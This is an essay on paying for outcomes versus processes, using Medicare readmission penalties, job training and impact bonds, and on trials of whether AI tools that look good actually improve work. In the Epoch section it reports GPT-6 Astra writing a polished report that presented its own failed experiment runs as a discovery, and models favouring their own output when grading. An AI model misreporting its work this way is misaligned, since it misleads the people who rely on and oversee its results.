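In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program on the theory that poor care or badly planned discharges cause many patients to return to hospital soon after leaving. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* explains that the programme first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and the maximum penalty rose from 1% to 3% of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments. By 2018 the penalties totalled nearly $2 billion, according to AJMC's *HRRP May Have Done More Harm for Patients With Heart Failure*.

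For each condition, Medicare calculates an *excess readmission ratio*. This is the hospital's readmission rate over three years, adjusted for how ill its patients are, divided by the rate expected at an average hospital with similar patients. Under the original formula, a hospital with a ratio above 1 lost roughly

payments for the condition × (ratio − 1)

up to the maximum. Suppose a hospital receives $2 million a year for heart failure patients, and 22% of them return when the expected share is 20%. Its ratio is 1.1, so it loses $200,000. If a readmission pays as much as a first stay, the two extra readmissions per hundred patients bring in only about $40,000. The hospital therefore loses five times what it gains from them, a much stronger incentive than most hospitals faced under Value-Based Purchasing. But *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* points out that about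 half of all hospitals will always face a penalty, however much they improve, because Medicare compares them with the national average.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, analysed 8.9 million hospital stays and found that the readmission rate for the three conditions fell from 22.14% before the law to 20.65% once the penalties were in force. The rate for conditions without penalties also fell, but by 0.35 percentage points less, a difference of about 40,000 hospitalizations a year.

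Even that gain depends on what counts as a readmission. A hospital can keep a patient "under observation", often on the same ward with the same staff, and bill the stay as outpatient care. Medicare's measure excludes these stays, whether a patient comes back for one or after one. Sabbatini and colleagues repeated their analysis with observation stays included.

| Change in 30-day readmission rate (percentage points) | Conditions with penalties | Other conditions | Difference |
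|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays included | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

The fall for the three conditions shrinks by more than half, and the advantage over other conditions disappears. Hospitals were not necessarily cheating, because during the same years Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays, and under a new rule, stays crossing fewer than two midnights generally should not be inpatient admissions. For conditions without penalties, observation stays also rose from 14.1% to 21.3% of all stays. Whatever the motive, the official rate improved while many patients were still coming back.

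Changes in coding also account for half to two-thirds of the fall in readmission rates after the programme's announcement, according to several studies cited by Sabbatini and colleagues. Around that time, a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker in the records, which raised the expected readmission rate and lowered the adjusted one, even if the same number of people returned to hospital.

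*Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals that depended more on Medicare did not reduce readmissions more than other hospitals did. If the penalties had worked, they should have, because they had more money to lose.

### Did the penalties cost lives?

A hospital could lower its readmission rate by turning away returning patients who need a bed, even if some of them then die at home. Researchers disagree about whether penalties for high readmission rates have increased deaths.

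*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) examined about nine million hospital stays from 2006 to 2014. Death rates within 30 days of leaving hospital rose from 7.4% to 9.2% for heart failure patients and from 7.6% to 8.6% for pneumonia patients, and fell slightly for heart attack patients. But after adjusting for patients' illnesses, the researchers found that death rates for heart failure and pneumonia patients were already rising before 2010, with no clear change in these trends when Congress passed the law creating the program or when the penalties began.

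A study led by Rishi Wadhera, published a few months later, found that deaths after discharge rose faster than the earlier trend for heart failure and pneumonia. Healthcare Dive reports that the post-discharge death rate for heart failure rose by 0.52 percentage points between 2010–2012 and 2012–2015. It also reports that a 2017 study in *JAMA Cardiology* had found more heart failure deaths as readmissions fell. But Wadhera's team found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission*, according to MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*. That count includes deaths in hospital, so some of the increase after discharge may reflect a change in where patients died.

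The two sides' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimate that heart failure deaths after discharge rose by an extra 0.006 percentage points a month once Congress passed the law, which adds up to 0.18 points over the 30 months before the penalties began. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 points fewer deaths to 0.45 points more, so their data are compatible with no harm and with about one extra death for every 220 patients. They also found that in-hospital deaths from heart failure, which had been falling steadily, almost stopped falling during those 30 months and then resumed their decline.

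Both teams compared trends over time because nearly every hospital faced the penalties, so neither can rule out other causes. The evidence does not establish that the penalties caused any deaths. But even a modest chance of harm is hard to justify when so little benefit remains once researchers include observation stays.

### Job training and the easiest clients

The United States had tried paying job-training centres for outcomes much earlier. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, centres earned bonuses based on how many trainees had jobs when they finished the programme and what wages they earned. The bonuses did not account for how the same people would have done without training.

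Suppose one centre trains 100 people and 75 get jobs, but 70 would have found work anyway. A second centre trains 100 people and 40 get jobs, but 20 would have found work anyway. If the centres are paid per job, the first earns almost twice as much, although the second had four times the effect. The first centre can earn even more by admitting only people who already have good prospects, which economists call *cream skimming*.

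Barnow and Smith (2004) conclude in their review *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* that performance management systems failed to raise the average effect of training but did lead centres to favour applicants who were likely to find work and to game the rules. One way to game them was through timing, because a centre's score depended on whether trainees had a job on the day it recorded them as leaving, and the centre had some choice of day. It could record a trainee with a job at once, and delay recording an unemployed one in the hope that they would find work. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed in research published in 2004 that centres used this freedom to improve their scores.

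At one centre that kept data on everyone who applied over two years, caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants rather than skimming the most employable, perhaps because they cared more about need than about the bonus.

The more serious problem was that the measure did not predict what training achieved. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used a randomized experiment that the government had run at some of the centres to compare the official short-term measures with training's effect on later earnings. A 2011 book chapter by the same researchers, using the same data from 16 of more than 600 centres, reports that the short-term measures did not predict long-term effects and that in some cases the two were negatively related. One reason could be that trainees who go on to further study earn less at first and more later, as Heckman and colleagues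 explain elsewhere in the book. A centre that encouraged further study would then lose money even though it had raised its trainees' later earnings.

They also found that skimming did little harm to the programme's total effect and may even have slightly increased it, which would make sense if people with better prospects gained at least as much from training. Skimming can still be unfair to the people left out. For a buyer, the more important lesson is that nobody checked whether a job on the last day, which was a proxy, was also a surrogate before paying for it.

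### A bond that paid for an effect

Educate Girls, an Indian charity, sends volunteers into village schools to teach basic reading and mathematics, and persuades families to enrol daughters who are out of school. From 2015 to 2018 it worked under a *development impact bond*, in which an investor pays for a programme up front and a donor repays the investor if the programme meets its targets. UBS Optimus Foundation invested $270,000, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation was the donor.

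*Educate Girls Development Impact Bond* (Kitzmüller, McManus and colleagues, 2018) reports the evaluation that determined the payments. The evaluators matched 282 villages in pairs and randomly chose one village in each pair for the programme. They tested pupils in reading and mathematics at the start and end of each school year, and visited absent pupils at home. About 80% of the payment depended on the total learning gain in the programme villages minus the total gain in the other villages.

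The target was 5,592 extra "learning levels", where one level is a step such as moving from reading words to reading a paragraph. The pupils gained 8,940, or 160% of the target. The partners had lowered the target from 6,664 in the first year, but the pupils' gains exceeded that figure too. On average, pupils in the programme learned 28% more than the others, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. This is a good result but not an exceptional one, since *Incentives for impact* notes that trials of remedial teaching in India have found effects from zero to 0.7. UBS Optimus got its money back with a return of 15% a year, about $144,000.

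Payment was deliberately based on total gains, so any progress a struggling girl made added to it. If the donor had paid for the average gain, each struggling girl who joined a school could have lowered the average and cost the investor money.

The charity also needed the comparison group to see which subjects its programme helped most. The programme's effect was about three times as large in mathematics and English as in Hindi. Pupils in the programme villages improved most in Hindi, but pupils elsewhere improved in it almost as much. A before-and-after study would have missed this and suggested that Hindi was the programme's strength, and the charity might then have put more effort into the subject it was helping least.

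After two years, the programme had reached only half its target. Brookings' *World’s first development impact bond for education shows successful achievement of outcomes* reports that the programme then grouped pupils by ability, held more sessions and visited children who were often absent. More than two-thirds of the total gain came in the final year. A contract that paid for delivering the original lessons might have prevented these changes.

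The evidence was weaker for some of what the donor bought. The remaining 20% of the payment was for enrolment, and Educate Girls enrolled 92% of the eligible girls against a target of 79%. Nobody knows how many of these girls would have enrolled anyway, because a census of the other villages would have cost too much. Newly enrolled girls, for whom there were also no comparable data, accounted for 14% of the total learning gain. Without their gains, the programme would still have reached 138% of its learning target.

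The trial shows that the teaching worked, but it can't show that the bond was the reason. As Brookings points out, that would require a comparison with the same programme funded by an ordinary grant.

### Outcome contracts in Britain

The Life Chances Fund, which supported 29 outcome contracts in England for services such as homelessness support and help with finding work, provides the closest thing to such a comparison. Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi (2026), in *Transforming Public Services*, report that the fund and local authorities had paid £125.8 million by September 2024. Of the 54,213 people who took part, 90% achieved at least one outcome. But the ten most common kinds of outcome in these contracts included joining the programme, taking part in it and completing a wellbeing assessment, which are closer to process measures.

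Only one of the 29 projects had a matched comparison. In Kirklees, in the north of England, the council had paid a group of organizations a fee to support vulnerable adults with housing, then moved almost all of them to a contract that paid for outcomes. The evaluators matched clients under the new contract with earlier clients of similar age, work history and benefit history. The newer clients were 5 percentage points more likely to be in work in the first year after the programme and 6 points more likely in the second. They earned about £400 to £500 a year more, a difference that chance could explain. The new contract cost £3,236 per person, compared with £4,856 under the old one.

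The results are encouraging, but the payment was only one of several changes. Kirklees also gained a new coordinating organization, a £250,000 fund for clients' individual needs, and a different style of support. Each caseworker had more clients on average, which may partly explain the lower cost. Because the two groups received help at different times, matching could not remove every difference in the job market or the benefits system.

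Another five projects helped people with mental health problems or learning disabilities into work. *Mental Health and Employment Partnership* (2025) reports that the evaluators could not get data on similar services under ordinary contracts. They compared different payment levels instead, and found that an extra £1,000 per outcome was associated with a 21% increase in job starts. That analysis covered only four sites, so other differences between them could explain the increase. Frontline staff were often unaware of the payments and said that helping their clients motivated them. The money had more influence on Social Finance, which managed the contracts and earned its whole fee from outcomes.

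How successful these projects look also depends on the target. Enfield achieved 49% of its best-case number of job starts and Shropshire achieved 75%, but similar shares of participants found a job, 35% in Enfield and 34% in Shropshire. Enfield looked worse mainly because far fewer people joined than forecast. A buyer who judged the projects by their targets would have mistaken a recruitment problem for poor job support.

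### How the money goes to the wrong provider

*Risk adjustment* is the usual remedy when providers serve different people. An analyst uses past data to predict how each person would do with an average provider, adds up the predictions, and compares the total with what happened. This corrects only for differences that appear in the data. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* reports that hospitals with many low-income patients were much more likely to face penalties despite the adjustment. Some of those patients may go home to places where recovery is harder, which a list of diagnoses doesn't capture. But adjusting for poverty can excuse hospitals that give poor patients worse care. Since fiscal year 2019, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that serve a similar share of poor patients.

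Chance matters most when a hospital treats few patients. Suppose two hospitals are equally good, and every patient has a 20% chance of readmission. One treats 50 heart failure patients and the other 1,000. The small hospital has a 29% chance of a readmission rate above 22%, while the large hospital's chance is about 5%. A simple ratio of actual to expected readmissions would therefore penalize many small hospitals for bad luck. Medicare's statistical model pulls small hospitals' results towards the average, which protects unlucky hospitals but also hides some bad ones.

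Luck also creates false improvement. If a buyer picks out the providers with the worst results, some of them will have had an unusually bad year, and their results will tend to improve whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When overall conditions stay the same,

expected result next year = average + *r* × (this year's result − average)

where *r* is the correlation between one year's results and the next. If the average readmission rate is 20%, the worst hospitals are at 26% and *r* is 0.5, their expected rate next year is 23%. A consultant paid for each point of improvement would collect three points' worth of fees for doing nothing. The same thing happens when a company gives an AI tool to its worst-performing teams first. It can avoid the mistake by choosing at random which of those teams get the tool, since the others should drift back towards the average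 just as far.

Finally, providers may lose money because of events they can't control. When Covid closed workplaces in 2020, the British employment projects lost income. Their investor's returns ranged from a loss of 6.8% in one project to a gain of 25.5% in another. Such risks raise the price and may keep small providers from bidding.

Payment for an effect can remove much of this risk. Suppose 40% of a programme's clients find work in a normal year, compared with 30% of a comparison group, and these figures fall to 28% and 18% in a recession. A programme paid per job would earn 30% less in the recession, while one paid for its effect would earn the same, because it still adds ten jobs per hundred clients. This protection is incomplete, since a recession may also make the programme less effective. But an anti-poverty bond in Uganda and Kenya, which also used a randomized comparison, paid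 its investors in full despite the pandemic, with a return of about 8% a year, according to Devex's *Development impact bond in Uganda, Kenya hits targets despite COVID-19*.

### When to pay for outcomes and when to pay for processes

Paying for outcomes suited Educate Girls because teaching could affect pupils' learning within the life of the contract, and there were enough pupils to measure the effect. The charity was free to change its methods and received results early enough to do so. Independent surveyors tested the pupils. Under the readmission penalties, by contrast, hospitals themselves chose whether to admit patients or keep them under observation, so they helped decide what counted as a readmission. An AI vendor whose own software labels cases as "resolved" can likewise influence its own results.

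Measurement on this scale costs money, and Kitzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that the bond was expensive relative to the programme. They suggest larger contracts and standard terms to spread the cost.

Paying for a process is the better choice when good trials have already shown that a step works and an outsider can check that the provider does it. The British employment projects used Individual Placement and Support, a method that involves finding people an ordinary job quickly and then helping them keep it. Reviewers score how closely a service follows the method out of 125, and the five areas with published scores ranged from 82 to 110. A buyer can reasonably pay for a high score, because trials support the method. But the share of participants who found work was nearly the same at every site, so there is little reason to pay much for the last few points.

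Process measures also make sense when the outcome is rare or many years away. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Too few patients die from such combinations at one hospital to base payment on deaths. The hospital could instead pay according to how many dangerous prescriptions doctors correct after a warning, and use the number of false alarms as a guardrail measure. Pharmacists would need to check a random sample. Otherwise, the vendor could raise its score by calling more combinations dangerous.

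A contract can also combine fixed payments with outcome payments. The organizations in the British employment projects received much of their money as fixed payments, so a bad year cost them less than it cost Social Finance. But the outcome payments were capped each year. Anastasiu and colleagues found that once a project reached its cap, Social Finance turned its attention to projects that could still earn money, and the successful project got less help.

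## When AI output looks good, do results improve?

Several research teams have measured both how good an AI system's output looked, or how much its users liked it, and how it affected their work. Results often didn't improve even when the output looked good or users liked the system. Benefits staff praised a tool that saved them almost no time, and programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But customer support agents resolved more problems with an AI assistant, and Swedish radiologists using AI screened for breast cancer with far fewer readings and no sign that they missed more tumours.

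### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator at the state's labour department decides whether the person qualifies. If the worker and the former employer give different accounts, the adjudicator writes to one or both with further questions. This fact-finding can take weeks, and many adjudicators keep spreadsheets of old questions to copy from. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how they built an AI tool with the department to draft these questions and tested it in a randomized trial.

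The tool's first model reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these and can add instructions. A second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Claims data could not leave the department's secure computing system, so the researchers chose a small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on questions that the department's most experienced adjudicators had written.

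Eight adjudicators each worked through ten old claims a week, using the tool in alternate weeks. They were randomly assigned to start with or without it. The researchers sampled 200 claims from people who had quit their jobs and gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. One adjudicator was promoted midway and did not finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800. Six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who had written them or whether the tool had been used.

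All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. Only half thought it saved them time.

On average, the adjudicators drafted questions four seconds faster with the tool. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in five (p = 0.8). Some simple claims went faster, but on complicated ones, editing used up the time the tool had saved. The adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the result (p = 0.37).

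The reviewers also compared some drafts with the questions that the department had sent when it first handled the claim. The model's unedited drafts won 54% of these 90 comparisons and lost 31%. Adjudicators who worked without the tool in the trial also beat the old questions, winning 56% of 105 comparisons and losing 26%, so something other than the tool had made their drafts better. A department that had only the model's result and the user survey would probably have adopted the tool.

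Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The department picked the eight adjudicators, who may have been more skilled than the average author of the old questions. They also worked under easier conditions, with no backlog and all the facts of a claim on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Any of these would have made the unaided drafts better and left less for the tool to improve.

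For this reason, Magesh and colleagues think the trial may understate the tool's value. They argue the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, so it would probably help when claims surge and the department hires novices. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. There were only ninety comparisons, and the evidence for the model's lead over the historical questions was weak (p = 0.1). When the reviewers compared the model's unedited drafts directly with the adjudicators' unaided ones, they favoured the adjudicators' drafts. A trial during a real backlog would show whether the tool helps then.

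The tool may also have made the adjudicators' work more consistent. Two of them said that it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without the tool well below their colleagues'. When the two used it, they asked 1.1 more questions on average, reviewers strongly preferred the assisted drafts, and the gap disappeared. Consistency matters in benefits decisions because a claimant's income should not depend on which adjudicator handles the case. But this finding is based on only two people, whom the researchers grouped together because of their answers to a survey. With only eight adjudicators, some way of dividing them is likely to produce a group that the tool seems to help.

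No claimant answered the questions that adjudicators wrote in the trial. The trial therefore could not test whether better questions would help claimants through fewer rounds of letters, faster decisions or fewer appeals, and Magesh and colleagues leave those outcomes to later research. It did test the claim that the tool saves staff time, and found no support for it. Vendors who demonstrated products during the project talked almost entirely about processing speed.

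### A chatbot that caseworkers seldom asked

A similar tool in Los Angeles did make caseworkers' answers more accurate in a test. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed a chatbot to answer caseworkers' questions about programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a randomized trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients. They estimate that seeing the chatbot's reply raised accuracy by an average of 40%, and by more on difficult questions.

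Nava then ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organizations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, and they sent it an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. Caseworkers had to decide to ask the chatbot, and mostly they did not, whereas the researchers in the trial had put an answer in front of them. Even if every answer was as helpful as in the trial, the chatbot could have improved only a small part of their work.

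The caseworkers' opinions were lukewarm. Forty percent would recommend the chatbot. Its Net Promoter Score, which is the share of users who would recommend a product minus the share who are unhappy with it, was 11, so about 29% were unhappy. Too few people answered the final survey to tell whether the chatbot made the job less stressful or easier to learn.

Caseworkers used the chatbot most where they had attended training and their managers kept encouraging them, and at sites that handled clients quickly instead of following them for months. This suggests the pilot might have gone better with more support, though sites that train their staff well probably differ in other ways too. Two of the six evaluators work for Nava, which had an interest in a good result, but Chen and colleagues reported the falling use plainly. The chatbot was built to help clients get benefits they would otherwise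 have missed, but neither study counted how many did.

### Programmers who felt faster

Colorado's adjudicators disagreed about whether their tool saved time. Programmers in an early 2025 trial of AI coding tools were much more confident that theirs did, and on average they were wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one.

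Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. At those rates, a job that would take two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it, but the programmer believed it had taken an hour and 36 minutes. Among outside experts, economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38%.

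The programmers defined each task before random assignment determined how they would do it. This is an important strength because earlier field studies measured lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Those studies found increases of 14% to 51%, but such counts can rise even if the project advances no faster.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. Its programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, and fewer than half had used the main editing tool before. They knew their code unusually well, so they had little to learn from an assistant. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the slowdown was plausible for the kinds of task developers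 had submitted, but objected to wider conclusions.

METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out AI having no effect on the time taken.

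METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

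Suppose AI saves a programmer 5% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four others, and all ten would take equally long by hand. The average saving is 27%. If the programmer submits only the first six tasks to a trial, because the other four would be miserable without AI, the trial will show a saving of 5%. An employer can have the same problem if it waits until staff depend on a tool before testing it.

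Other evidence on programmers is more plentiful but harder to interpret. In May, METR (2026) asked people how AI affected their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced, but cautioned that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers' gains persisted into 2026, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

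More bugs per developer could mean that each developer writes more code. The rise in incidents *per change* is more worrying, since writing more code does not by itself raise that rate. But these trends have no comparison group, and companies may have changed many other things in the same period.

### Code that passes the tests

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark contributed to the high expectations. It uses automated tests to check a model's solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. When METR ran its first trial, the best models could solve roughly 40% to 52% of these problems on their own, so it was natural to assume that programmers would work faster with them.

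In March 2026, METR (2026) checked what the scores meant by having four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark review 296 solutions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each solution into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

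That last figure shows how much reviewers differ, so METR adjusted for it by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's, and they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but did not meet the project's standards for clear, tidy code.

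The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The comparison favored the models in one respect, since METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that contributors write their own tests. The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the grader's from one model to the next, which is weak evidence that the gap between them was widening, but this pattern mostly vanished when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

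Tests can also wrongly reject working code. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked. That is too few to explain the gap in its study, but it doesn't show how common the fault is in other benchmarks.

### Equal benchmark scores, different work

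Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch's index of benchmark results was a good guide in this case, since it also put the two models close together, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

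A month later, the index was a poor guide to performance on the graded work. The successor models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again roughly level on the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the graded work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A buyer who relied on the index would have seen little reason to prefer either model.

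The size of the gap depends on the work Epoch does and how its staff grade it, so a law firm or a hospital might find a different gap, or none. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A buyer who saved money by having a model do the grading could therefore have missed some of the faults.

None of the six models Epoch tried in November met Epoch's standard for an employee on any of the tasks. A score of 65% does not mean that a model saves 65% of the work, because somebody has to find and repair the rest. In one October test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrote a good-looking report that presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying.

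The scores also leave out some successes, which holds the average down. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Like a benchmark, Epoch's grades measure output. To predict an effect on the work, Hong and colleagues would also need to know how long an employee takes to correct a draft, compared with starting from scratch.

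### AI that writes doctors' notes

AI note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, listen to a medical appointment and draft the record of it. Doctors can easily see whether a note reads well, but it is harder to tell whether the software saves them time, and the answer depends heavily on what it is compared with.

*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of early studies, describes a study of 3,442 physicians. Those who used a scribe cut the time they spent on each patient's notes from 5.3 minutes to 4.8, a saving of 30 seconds. Over the same period, physicians in the same organization who did not use one also went from 5.0 minutes to 4.7. The users saved only 12 seconds more than the non-users, so most of their apparent gain would have come without the scribe.

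The table compares this study with five others. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes the trial by Majid Afshar and colleagues, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarizes the study by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues. Paul Lukac and colleagues ran their trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with two products, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot.

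| Clinicians | Compared with | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 dermatologists | Themselves, earlier | 22% less per day |
| 19 frequent users | Themselves, earlier | 29% less per visit |
| 3,442 physicians | Colleagues who did not use a scribe | About 12 seconds less per visit |
| 8,581 clinicians (Rotenstein) | Colleagues who did not adopt a scribe | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours |
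| 66 practitioners (Afshar) | Practitioners still waiting for a scribe, in random order | About 22 minutes less per day |
| 238 physicians (Lukac) | Randomly chosen physicians without a scribe | Nabla 9.5% less, DAX Copilot no clear change |

Both randomized trials found that scribes can save some time, though not with every product. DAX Copilot and Nabla do the same job, but only one of them clearly saved time at that hospital system, and a buyer could not have predicted this by comparing sample notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pools results from several studies, rates the evidence of time savings as uncertain, and its combined estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate loss.

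Doctors choose when to use AI scribes, and this can distort the figures. In one emergency department, they used a scribe for 11% of eligible patients, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70% of that use. Documentation took 28% less time for those visits, but the patients tended to be less ill, and their notes are probably shorter in any case.

The saving also depends on what the AI replaces. A small pilot without random assignment in another emergency department compared an AI scribe with human scribes, who write the notes while the doctor talks. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

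The evidence on how doctors feel is stronger. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 51.9% of clinicians reported burnout before they had a scribe and 38.8% did 30 days later. That study had no comparison group, and people who have just received a new tool may be unusually hopeful. But the randomized trials also found improvements. On a workload scale from 0 to 400, physicians in Lukac's trial scored 40 points lower with DAX Copilot and 32 points lower with Nabla than those without a scribe. Practitioners in Afshar's trial reported less exhaustion.

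These scores are opinions too, and the doctors knew whether they had a scribe. But only doctors can report how exhausted they are, and a hospital that wants to keep its staff has good reason to care. The programmers in METR's trial had a harder question to answer, because they had to guess how long each task would have taken if they had done it differently. A buyer can put some trust in users who say a tool makes their day less tiring, but much less in their estimates of the time it saves.

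None of these findings concerns the patients' health. In Afshar's trial, notes met billing rules better with the AI, which is good for the hospital's income but may or may not affect its patients.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) went further and counted an outcome that matters to patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

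The first results looked excellent. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about as common, at 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without it.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman who learns of one may have unnecessary surgery. There was also a risk that a single radiologist, reassured by a low score, would miss a tumour that two would have caught. Detection rates don't show how often either happens. Lång's team therefore planned from the start to count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers include tumours that the screening missed and tend to be more aggressive.

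The team published this count in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per thousand). The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly passed. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI screening missed no more dangerous cancers than the standard procedure, but it does not establish that AI screening missed fewer.

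This makes the saving in radiologists' time a real gain, because the women's screening was no worse. It is less clear whether the extra detections helped the women. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of the other extra tumours would presumably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that the screening found, rose from 74% to 81%, but this does not settle the question, because finding more harmless tumours would also raise it.

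Interval cancers are a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to count. The trial also tested one product in one region, with experienced radiologists. Even so, the trial was unusually complete because it used random assignment, measured a patient outcome and had a limit on acceptable harm that the researchers set before they saw the data.

### Support agents who resolved more problems

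Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the clearest success in office work, a 15% rise in issues resolved per hour. The support agents they studied helped small businesses with accounting and similar software. An AI assistant suggested replies during chats. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving more weight to those in which a top agent had solved the customer's problem quickly.

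The least skilled and least experienced agents gained the most, resolving about 30% more issues an hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often. When the software went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

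The company staggered the rollout without randomizing it, and managers may have chosen which teams went first. But the gain appeared soon after agents got access and was largest where one would expect an assistant that imitates good agents to help.

### Why some tools helped and others did not

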